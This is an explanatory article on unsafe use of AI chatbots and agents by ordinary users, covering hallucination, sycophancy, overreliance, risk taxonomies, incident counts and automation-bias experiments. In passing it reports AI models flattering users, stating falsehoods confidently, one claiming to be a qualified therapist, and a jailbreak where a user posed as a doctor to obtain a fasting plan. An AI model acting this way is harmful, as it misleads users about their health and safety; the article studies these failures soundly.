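# Unsafe Use of AI Systems by Ordinary Users

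## What is unsafe use of an AI system?

Unsafe use of an AI system is use that exposes the user or other people to avoidable harm that nobody intends. For example, someone might follow a chatbot's wrong advice, let an AI system act in their accounts without checking what it does, or give a chatbot a file that should have stayed private.

A man who takes a prescribed heart tablet every evening has slept badly for a week. He asks the AI assistant that came with his phone whether he can take a herbal sleeping remedy with the tablet. The reply is quick, fluent and friendly, and it gets both product names right. But it wrongly states that the two are safe together, when the remedy strengthens the tablet's effect. He takes both, gets up in the night, faints and breaks his wrist.

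The man is the user. The company that built the language model behind the assistant is the developer. The phone company, which licensed that model and put it into a product under its own name, is the deployer. One firm is often both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, builds the GPT models and also offers ChatGPT. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. In the man's case, the wrong sentence came from the developer's model, but the deployer chose what surrounded it, such as a warning, a link to a pharmacist or nothing at all.

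Lawyers use some of these words differently. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines a "deployer" as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that uses a chatbot would be a deployer, but the man with the sleeping remedy would not. The phone company would probably count as a "provider", the Act's word for whoever puts a system on the market under their own name.

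His injury happened in four steps. First, he asked a question without mentioning his dose or his other tablets, which a pharmacist would have asked about. Second, the assistant gave a false answer. Third, he decided to act on it without reading the leaflet in the box. Fourth, he fell, which was partly bad luck, since another man might have slept soundly and never learned that the answer was wrong. A better question, a correct answer or a glance at the leaflet would have prevented the fall. "Unsafe use" here refers to his decision to act on the answer, and using the term does not clear the developer or the deployer of responsibility.

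### How a chatbot comes to give a wrong answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The software does not check a table of drug interactions unless the deployer has connected the model to one.

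The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever its prediction is wrong. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further to make it useful. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps a lot in mathematics and other fields where each step can be checked.

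A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

A system that almost never misspells a word can still invent a birthday, because birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled pictures, a program learns to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will teach it to work out an animal's date of birth. Pre-training is harder still, because the text has no labels marking which statements are true.

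Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a bound. They use the language model to judge a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors. The judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the judge's error rate. Two corrections loosen this bound, but both are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (a birthday question has 364 wrong answers and one right one) and the model's probabilities fit its training text well. Where there is no pattern to learn, the judge can do little better than chance, so the model must make frequent errors when it writes. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

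The man was asking about something that, like most people's birthdays, rarely appears in text. Many web pages discuss taking painkillers with alcohol, but perhaps only a handful mention his tablet together with his remedy. The model could still answer in the style of a pharmacist, because that style is common in the text it learned from.

Post-training should remove such errors, but it removes only some of them. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while one that admits it doesn't know has none. Tuning a model to score well on these tests therefore teaches it to guess, just as similar scoring encourages students to bluff in written exams.

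OpenAI says hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a more pessimistic result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as a hallucination. By that definition, even "I don't know" would seem to count as a failure, though for a user it plainly isn't one. The man would have been far better off with a refusal. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that hallucinations had generally become less likely, but that systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks and that no combination of methods gave the reliability that critical fields require.

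Sycophancy, a different fault, is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers trace it to post-training, where the model learns to give answers that people approve of, which are not always accurate. People who rate answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a subtraction example to distinguish agreement from praise. If a user writes that 18 minus 12 is 5, a model that repeats the wrong answer shows sycophantic agreement, and one that also tells the user they are fantastic shows sycophantic praise as well.

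Not every definition of sycophancy requires a factual error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply shifts towards it; and the shift weakens independent judgement or needed correction. Warmth alone does not qualify, nor does agreement with a user who is right. This wider definition includes replies that contain no false sentence but leave out an objection the user needed to read.

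Suppose the man had written, "It's only herbal, so it should be fine with my tablet, right?" The model might wrongly say "yes" because of a gap in what it had learned, because his wording encouraged it to agree, or both. He couldn't tell which from the reply.

### The definition and its three forms

Unsafe use means using a deployed AI system, without intent to harm, in a way that exposes the user or others to avoidable harm. This definition excludes accidents in a developer's laboratory, because the system has not been deployed, and voice-cloning fraud, because the user intends harm.

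"Avoidable" harm has to mean harm that a reasonable precaution, in proportion to what was at stake, would have prevented. Users could avoid nearly all harm from wrong answers by checking every sentence against a reliable source, but they would then have little reason to use a chatbot. This definition doesn't specify who should have taken the precaution.

This definition is narrower than some others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, a database that sorts more than 1,700 risks drawn from earlier frameworks, has a category named "Overreliance and unsafe use". It includes harm from inappropriate use in critical situations, such as a medical emergency, but also emotional dependence on a chatbot and criminals' exploitation of a user's trust. Privacy is a separate category, mainly about systems that leak or infer personal data, so the repository has no obvious place for users who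 enter too much personal information.

The most familiar form of unsafe use is acting on an output without adequate checking. For example, a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa, reads that she doesn't, and learns at the check-in desk that she does. Accepting a wrong output because you trust it more than it deserves is called overreliance. *Unmitigated?* (2026), in its survey of large companies' responses to AI risks, quotes Microsoft's description of users who "accept incorrect or incomplete AI outputs". The word "incomplete" is useful because an answer about a visa can be accurate for most passports but omit the rule that applies to hers. How much checking is adequate depends on the stakes. A film recommendation needs none, while an answer about a heart tablet should be checked with a pharmacist or at least against the leaflet.

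People also hand over tasks without adequate supervision. The system is usually an agent, meaning an AI system that acts through software or accounts, for example by sending email, buying goods or editing files. Someone might ask an agent to clear old messages out of an inbox, leave it unattended, and return to find that it has deleted the only copy of a lease. A person using a chatbot has a chance to reconsider before acting on its output. An agent can remove that chance, which is why Bengio and colleagues say its failures can do more harm. Simpler automation can create the same problem. *Artificial intelligence overreliance*, guidance from the Isle of Man's government, warns that too much trust becomes a bigger problem once a model's outputs trigger actions through automated workflows. It adds that people may assume the AI has checked something when it has not.

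The last form is disclosing information that should stay private. A woman wants help understanding a letter from her mother's hospital, so she pastes in the whole thing, including her mother's name, date of birth, diagnosis and patient number. In the visa and sleeping remedy examples, a false answer caused the harm. Here, she exposes the records when she sends the message, even if the explanation she gets back is excellent. She also puts her mother at risk, who never used the chatbot and may not know that it exists.

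Real cases mix these forms. An agent needs access to an inbox to tidy it, so the person who delegates this chore also discloses years of correspondence, much of it written by other people.

Experts disagree, sometimes within a single survey, about how much to blame users for unsafe use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked specialists to rank AI risks, quotes one who expected harm to come less from malfunction than from "unsafe usage by people who don't understand their limitations". Another comment places responsibility on deployers if they don't use existing methods to reduce overreliance. The two views are compatible, because people may misunderstand a product as a result of how a company chose to offer it.

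### Why general-purpose chatbots make the problem harder

Makers of ordinary products manage risk by starting from a purpose. For example, the maker of a blood-pressure monitor designs it for use on an adult's upper arm, says so in the manual, tests the device for that use and works out what could go wrong. The EU's AI Act takes the same approach. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

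A general-purpose chatbot fits badly into this scheme. In *Appropriateness is all you need!*, Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023) start with the example of a hammer, which is a safe tool although it can kill. "Safe" here means safe for its intended purpose, with some allowance for users' mistakes. But a general-purpose chatbot is intended to discuss almost any topic, so asking one about the sleeping remedy was an ordinary use of the product.

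Companies try to narrow the purpose of their models in writing. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, general-purpose models carry statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for decisions about health. A limit that appears only in the terms of use, and not in the conversation, is weak. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, points out in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* that nobody regulates these tools as medical devices or has validated them for health care. A company that adapts such a model to one medical task still faces part of the problem. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the models' general capabilities conflict with EU medical device rules, which require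 the maker to define, estimate, reduce and monitor a product's risks.

A general chatbot also has no trained operator. Hospitals teach nurses to run an infusion pump and which of its alarms to take seriously, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, including a child or a frightened patient. Kempt and colleagues point out that safety is always safety for somebody, so a designer has to plan for the foreseeable users as well as the intended ones. For a free chatbot, that means nearly everyone. A general assistant also has no validated medical purpose. Even for dedicated medical AI products, which do have one, the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that delegates at the British medicines regulator's February 2026 workshop doubted that lay users could recognise when a product had drifted outside the purpose its maker had validated.

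The interface doesn't help users notice when the stakes change either. Medicine comes in a box with a leaflet, and often from a pharmacist, while a recipe comes in a cookbook. A chatbot presents medical advice and recipes in the same text box, typeface and helpful tone. Even the same sentence can be harmless to one user and risky to another, and the difference may lie in something the user never thought to type. For example, the MHRA delegates discussed the recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is lifestyle advice for most people but which they thought could count as medical advice for a patient on obesity medication.

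## How does unsafe use differ from malicious misuse and from a fault in the model?

Suppose the man who fainted complains to the phone company. The company might say he misused its assistant by trusting it over the leaflet, and he might say the assistant was faulty. Both would have a point. Part of their disagreement would be over the word "misuse", which researchers use both for trusting a machine too much and for using one to hurt people.

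A model fault is a wrong or unwanted output or action by the AI system, whatever the user did. Malicious misuse is use by someone who intends to harm, deceive or defraud others. Intent usually separates malicious misuse from unsafe use. Unsafe use is harder to separate from model faults, because many accidents need both a false answer and somebody who acts on it.

### Definitions from aviation and medicine

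In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people work with automated systems, such as those that land aircraft. They defined "use" as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" meant relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" meant neglecting automation that would have helped. "Abuse" meant designers or managers automating a function without due regard for how well people would then perform.

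The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. By this definition, the crew misused the system, although they meant no harm.

Disuse often starts with false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in one check out of 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of checks without one. The crew will hear about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and will probably learn to ignore them all. Harm from ignored alarms falls outside unsafe use, which requires someone to rely on a system or give it something, but it is a reason not to simply tell people to trust machines less.

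The four categories don't cover saboteurs or fraudsters, but medical device regulators have a category that does. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), a non-binding guide for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines "use error" and "abnormal use". A "use error" is an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user didn't expect. The result must have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and device failure must not be the only cause. "Abnormal use" is an intentional act or omission that reflects rule-breaking, recklessness or sabotage, and that the design of the user interface could not reasonably have prevented.

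The definition of use error allows for mixed causes. If a nurse misreads a dose because the display has partly failed, the hazard comes from both a use error and a device failure. The FDA recognises hazards from use, hazards from device failure, and hazards that combine the two.

These definitions fit chatbots less well. A use error begins with something the manufacturer didn't expect, but anyone who offers a general-purpose chatbot should expect people to ask it about their health and believe the reply. Abnormal use also groups reckless users with malicious ones, so a nurse who knowingly skips a safety step because she is in a hurry could fall into the same category as one who wants to injure a patient.

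This boundary matters because manufacturers may leave abnormal use out of their usability testing. According to Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating*, the FDA and the international standard IEC 62366 both allow this, but IEC 62366 defines abnormal use much more broadly. A broader definition means manufacturers have to study less of how people actually use their devices.

### How AI researchers sort the same harms

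Language models brought the problem to people with no training as operators. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas. One area, malicious uses, covers people who use a model to cause harm on purpose. Another, misinformation, includes wrong drug dosages and bad legal advice. A third, human-computer interaction, covers harms that arise when users trust a model too much or treat it as human-like, and it includes "overreliance or unsafe use". In an invented example, an anxious user asks for help and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist.

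Weidinger and colleagues attribute this overtrust to anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in things that aren't human. Because the system writes like a person, users credit it with other human abilities, such as empathy and rational thought, and expect too much of it. They can do this even when they know it is a machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) has since divided the subject much more finely, listing 21 concerns in five groups.

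But people can also overtrust a chatbot because it has usually been right. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model which is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one which is right half the time, because people would rely on it more heavily. The better model makes one fiftieth as many errors per answer, so it would cause more accidents only if people acted on more than fifty times as many of its answers without checking them. The claim is more plausible for the severity of accidents, since few people would ask a model that was wrong half the time about their heart medication.

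The wrong dosage and the misplaced trust may be part of the same accident, but they appear in different parts of this taxonomy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository would also separate them, with the dosage under false or misleading information and the trust under "Overreliance and unsafe use". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that the initiative's researchers put each risk in the single most relevant category but do not treat the categories as mutually exclusive. Someone counting entries under "Overreliance and unsafe use" would therefore miss some cases of it and include some malicious cases in which criminals exploit users' trust.

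The MIT repository also has a causal scheme, which records three things about each risk:

- **Entity:** whether the risk comes from a decision or action by an AI system, by a human, or by something else or something unclear.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether it arises before or after the system is deployed.

Voice-cloning fraud is easy to classify as human, intentional and after deployment. The man's broken wrist was unintentional and came after deployment, but it is harder to say which entity caused it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, applies the scheme with fuller definitions, which include improper use of AI systems among the human causes. However, these definitions require a main cause, and there is no option for "AI and human together". An automated classification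 put 8 of 988 incidents under "other", the option that includes ambiguous cases. Mixed causes are probably much more common than that, but a classifier has little way to record them.

Intent in this scheme also differs from malice. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay as her own gets the outcome she expected, so it would count as intentional even if she means no harm.

Some taxonomies don't try to separate malice from accident. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, defines "Misuse" as the use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes". This category includes deepfakes, disinformation campaigns and "shadow AI", which usually means employees using AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. Huwyler placed 81 of 133 recent incidents in it, but that figure doesn't show how many of the people involved meant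 harm. The broad category makes some sense for his purpose, which is to help companies estimate financial losses, because a company may face a lawsuit whether or not the harm was intended. It is much less useful for prevention, because a warning about invented citations might help a careless lawyer but wouldn't stop a fraudster.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI harms mainly by intent. Intentional harm comes from systems built to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harm comes from AI failures, failures of human oversight, and deploying a system in a setting where it does damage despite working as designed, which Hoffmann calls "integration harm".

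One of Hoffmann's examples of failed oversight concerns an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. The testing organisation used voice recognition to detect people who had sent someone else to sit the test. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have alerted anybody, yet the human reviewers classified more than half of those tests as invalid. The government then cancelled visas. The software made the errors, but two reviewers had to check its output and could have stopped it.

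Hoffmann's categories resemble the distinction between model faults and unsafe use, but her examples of failed oversight mostly involve people with a formal duty to supervise, such as test reviewers, doctors and drivers. It is less clear where she would put someone at home using a phone to ask an AI system about a herbal remedy.

### What 499 incidents show

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to count these causes. The team took incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, and kept the 499 in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. Two researchers coded a random tenth of these together as training, coded the rest independently, and met to settle every disagreement.

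For each incident, they recorded who was harmed, the kind of harm, and which "failure modes" contributed. A failure mode could lie in the technology, in its makers or users, or in the society around it. They identified 14, and more than one could apply to an incident.

| Stage at which the failure arose | Count | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
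| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), weakness against adversarial prompting (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about the model's capabilities or limits (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

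The four kinds of use add up to 308 instead of 301, presumably because a few incidents had more than one.

In the table, malicious use accounts for 198 codings, hallucination for 56 and improper use for only 23. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that people cause far more trouble than models do, and that most of those people act maliciously. Many of the malicious incidents involved deepfakes, including impersonations of executives, fake endorsements and pornographic images of people who had not consented.

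But the figure of 23 depends heavily on a narrow definition. Li and colleagues recorded improper use only when someone used AI for a task that requires a professional licence or training, or that falls under industry standards, and then failed to review the output properly. This definition covers a lawyer who files invented cases, but not a traveller who trusts a chatbot about her visa or the woman who pasted in her mother's hospital letter. It would probably miss most unsafe use at home.

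The six cases of "unanticipated use" show that how a case is classified depends heavily on the coder's point of view. This failure mode applies when a developer fails to foresee a plausible use of the system, so the user's unexpected behaviour counts as the developer's oversight.

Li and colleagues coded fake citations as both hallucination and improper use, because the system had invented the cases and the courts had held the users at least partly responsible for not checking them. Adding the totals for the two codes would therefore count some incidents twice. Li and colleagues considered both failures necessary for the harm, so preventing either one would have prevented it, and it makes little sense to call only one of them the cause.

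The counts also don't show how common each problem is. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and it has to become public before anyone can record it. Li and colleagues expect them to contain too many sensational and familiar cases, such as deepfakes, and too few cases of people using AI at work or university without permission, since those people have good reason to hide it. Fake citations may also be easy to find, because lawyers file them in public and their opponents have a strong incentive to check them. The man who fainted might never realise that the assistant had been wrong, and would be unlikely to tell a journalist if he did.

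The coding also overstates some harm, because the coders assumed the worst case when a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed. When a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong and had seriously harmed her.

An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harms were not malicious and that most fell on the person using the system. In Li and colleagues' sample, most incidents harmed people or groups who had not used the system, and malicious use was the most common failure mode, although it appeared in only about 40% of incidents. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, and they may well be right, since older systems couldn't clone a voice. But some of the difference could come from the method, because they classified incidents by hand and the earlier team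 used language models.

### A test from three questions

The common features of the fake-citation cases suggest a simple test. The test is to ask whether the harm would still have followed if the output had been right, if the user had checked it, or if the user had meant no harm, changing one of these at a time and keeping the rest of the case the same. If a change would have prevented the harm, the part it changed was a necessary cause.

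When a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and files one that doesn't exist, the incident combines a model fault with unsafe use. There would have been no harm if the case had been real, or if the lawyer had looked it up and removed it. He meant no harm, so the incident is not malicious misuse. This classification matches the two codes that Li and colleagues gave such incidents.

Suppose a fraudster clones a finance director's voice and phones an employee with an order to transfer money. This is malicious misuse, because the harm would disappear only if he had honest intentions. The output already does what he wants, and checking it more carefully would only make the theft more likely to succeed. The employee could have prevented the loss by calling the director back, but she isn't the user of the AI system, so her mistake doesn't make the fraud unsafe use.

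A father asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give his two-year-old daughter. The chatbot gives a figure that is ten times too high, and he gives her that dose without checking the label. Either a correct figure or a look at the label would have protected her, so the harm has two causes, a fault in the model and unsafe use.

But suppose he asks only for "the dose", receives the correct adult dose and gives it to the child. The fault is all in the use if the answer only had to be accurate for the words he typed. By the standard of a competent pharmacist, though, the chatbot should have asked who the medicine was for. That standard seems fairer here, because a person who doesn't know that children need a different dose can't be expected to mention the child's age. Weidinger and colleagues similarly warn that an answer can do harm by omitting critical information, even if nothing in it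 is false.

In other cases, the user could hardly have checked the answer. In another of Weidinger and colleagues' invented examples, someone with a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision asks whether they are in danger, and the chatbot replies that they are probably just hungover. These can be symptoms of an aneurysm, which needs emergency treatment. Someone that ill may not have the time or clarity of mind to seek a second opinion. If they had no reasonable way to check, the accident is due only to the fault in the model.

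For private information, "checked" in this test has to mean "taken a reasonable precaution", such as deleting a name before pasting in a letter. "The output" has to mean everything the user relied on. If a filing contains two invented cases, correcting only one would still leave the other to anger the judge, so testing each separately would wrongly rule out the model's errors as a cause. Even when the test works, it identifies necessary causes but doesn't measure how much each contributed.

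### Cases that don't fit neatly

A man wants to fast for two weeks. The chatbot refuses to write him a plan, so he claims to be a doctor doing research, gets the plan and ends up in hospital. He lied, but only to software, and he hurt only himself. This is unsafe use because he wanted to lose weight and didn't want to become ill.

The existing taxonomies would classify his case in different ways. Huwyler lists getting round a model's safeguards ("jailbreaking") under Misuse. Li and colleagues count a system's misbehavior in response to adversarial prompts as a development problem. Under the FDA's definition, his rule-breaking counts as abnormal use only if better design could not reasonably have stopped him. His case hardly meets that condition, because one made-up sentence was enough to get past the safeguard.

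Neither term covers users who get round a safeguard in order to injure themselves, because unsafe use excludes intended harm and malicious misuse requires a victim other than the user. It seems better to admit this gap than to stretch either definition, especially as OpenAI cited misuse in its defence when the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company.

The three questions don't distinguish professionals who knowingly skip checks from those who don't know checks are needed, because the questions concern causes and the causes are the same. For example, two lawyers might file the same case invented by a chatbot. One has never heard that chatbots make things up, as a Canadian lawyer mentioned by Li and colleagues claimed about herself. The other knows this very well but skips the check because it is late and he is tired.

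The second lawyer is more to blame. Hoffmann writes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle, and her report sensibly treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. The lawyer's conduct is still unsafe use as long as he believes the citations are real. If he thinks they are probably false and signs the filing anyway, he is deceiving the court, which is malicious misuse by the definition above.

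Researchers classify students' hidden use of AI in different ways. Weidinger and colleagues mention cheating in exams under malicious uses, and the MIT repository groups cheating with fraud and scams. Li and colleagues include it in "undisclosed or unwelcome use", their category for AI used where others expect human skill, labour or creativity. Hoffmann calls AI-written homework a non-malicious misuse and sets it aside.

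Classifying the harms instead of the student resolves much of this disagreement. Her teacher marks work she didn't do. That harm depends on deception, so it is malicious misuse in the defined sense, although "malicious" is a strong word for a fifteen-year-old with a deadline. She also fails to learn how to write an essay. That would happen even if she told her teacher everything, so it is unsafe use.

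Emotional reliance is the hardest case for this test. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening for eight months. Its replies are kind and contain no errors, but he gradually stops phoning his friends and ends up lonelier than before. Something has plainly gone wrong, yet the test doesn't identify a cause, because the replies were already correct, there was no fact to check, and he meant no harm.

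Incident databases are not much help here. Hoffmann notes that the effects of AI companions on human relationships rarely appear as individual incidents, and Li and colleagues say the same of harms that build up over time. Controlled trials can tell us more. Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). The voice versions at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

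The MIT repository groups emotional dependence with unsafe use. This can be defended if, across the whole pattern of use, a reasonable precaution such as a time limit would have prevented the harm. But the product can also be judged on the whole pattern. A chatbot that never encourages a lonely man to ring a friend may be at fault over eight months even if each reply was fine. Until there is better evidence about whether limiting use or changing the chatbot would help, emotional dependence is best treated as a borderline case.

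### Does the label blame the user?

Many people object to words like "misuse" and "unsafe use" because they seem to blame users for choices that companies made. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists features of language models that can encourage overreliance. The models ask follow-up questions, express empathy, imitate experts with citations and confident phrasing, and tend to agree with the user. Users didn't design these features, so it is odd to criticize them for believing a system that was trained to sound like an expert.

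Hoffmann describes an investigation by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, into crashes involving driver-assistance systems in partly automated cars. The agency used the term "automation complacency" for drivers who trusted the system too much and stopped paying attention. But it also found many crashes in which the system had handed control back less than one second before impact, when few drivers could have done much, however attentive they were. NHTSA concluded that inappropriate design choices had at least partly caused the complacency.

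The usual reply is that calling something "unsafe use" identifies a cause without blaming the user. Medical-device regulation separates cause from blame in this way. An FDA slide presentation quotes the agency's position that user error "is still considered to be a nonconformity", meaning a failure to meet requirements, because the manufacturer should have considered human factors during design. The agency's list of use-related hazards likewise includes uses that the manufacturer could have anticipated but didn't, and inappropriate habits that it anticipated but did nothing about. In each case, the user's action is the cause, but the manufacturer is still responsible. Parasuraman and Riley made the same point in 1997, writing that abuse of automation by designers and managers can promote misuse by operators. Experts on AI risk seem to agree, since those surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks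 from Artificial Intelligence* judged users among the most vulnerable but assigned developers and governance bodies the most responsibility.

This reply is right in principle, but it works only if people keep cause and blame separate. They can easily slip from "the user could have prevented this" to "the user should fix this". Li and colleagues, for example, argue from their improper-use cases that the public needs basic education about AI. That might help the lawyer who didn't know that chatbots invent cases. But by their own account, the harm also required the hallucination, so the same incidents equally support building a chatbot that looks up every citation before showing it.

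## Why do people act on wrong answers?

The lawyer who filed an invented case could have looked it up in a few minutes, and the man who took the sleeping remedy could have read the leaflet in the box. But carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain these mistakes, because in experiments most people accept wrong answers from AI systems, and many still do when a mistake costs them money. A wrong answer usually looks like a right one, and since most answers are right, people who check usually find no error.

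### How researchers measure overreliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim et al.) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling, because the two don't always occur together. Someone can trust a chatbot and never act on its answers, or distrust it and copy its answer anyway because a form is due in ten minutes.

Most experiments follow a pattern from older research on human advisers. A participant answers a question, receives advice and answers again. If the question has a few fixed options, researchers measure how often people switch to the adviser's answer (the "switch fraction"). For numerical questions, they use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice. If you guess that a town has 10,000 inhabitants, a chatbot's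 estimate is 20,000 and you change your answer to 17,000, the weight is 0.7.

Neither figure alone measures overreliance, because moving towards good advice is sensible. Researchers also need to know which advice was wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. They can then record how often people accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. Both rates matter, because someone who accepts everything will never reject correct advice but will上 accept all the wrong advice too.

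Ibrahim and colleagues point out that in real conversations an answer can be partly right, a long chat has no single moment of decision, and advice about a career or a marriage often has no correct version to compare it with. They want researchers to check whether people got what they wanted, weeks later if necessary. Nearly all the experiments below use short questions with known answers, so they are much better evidence about factual errors than about bad life advice.

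### Confident wording

A reader who knows nothing about a subject can still judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, together with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right.

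The team compared these estimates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its answer. Users don't normally see this number. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

The team compared participants and models on calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If people give 90% confidence to a group of answers and only 60% are correct, that group is off by 30 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. It was much larger for the participants than for the models, and on multiple-choice questions the participants were mostly overconfident. Some of this probably comes from how the team chose the questions. They covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone who expected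 the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident.

The other comparison, which is harder to explain away, measures how often participants trusted a randomly chosen correct answer more than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations trusted the correct answer more about 59% or 60% of the time, while the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

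In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. People were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and more confident in answers with longer explanations, apparently because they took length as a sign of accuracy. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Training can make the wording problem worse. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that people who rate answers for developers often prefer confident ones, whether or not they are correct. A system's confidence can also spread to its users. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a very confident system stayed more confident when they no longer had it.

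### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied it in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first but can be rejected with a little thought. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others.

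Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted a chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They noticed some of the errors, but many of them could have solved these puzzles alone. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), published by the researchers' own business school, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over people who had no chatbot, and wrong advice lowered it by 15. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. However, PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that a small bonus and immediate feedback raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%.

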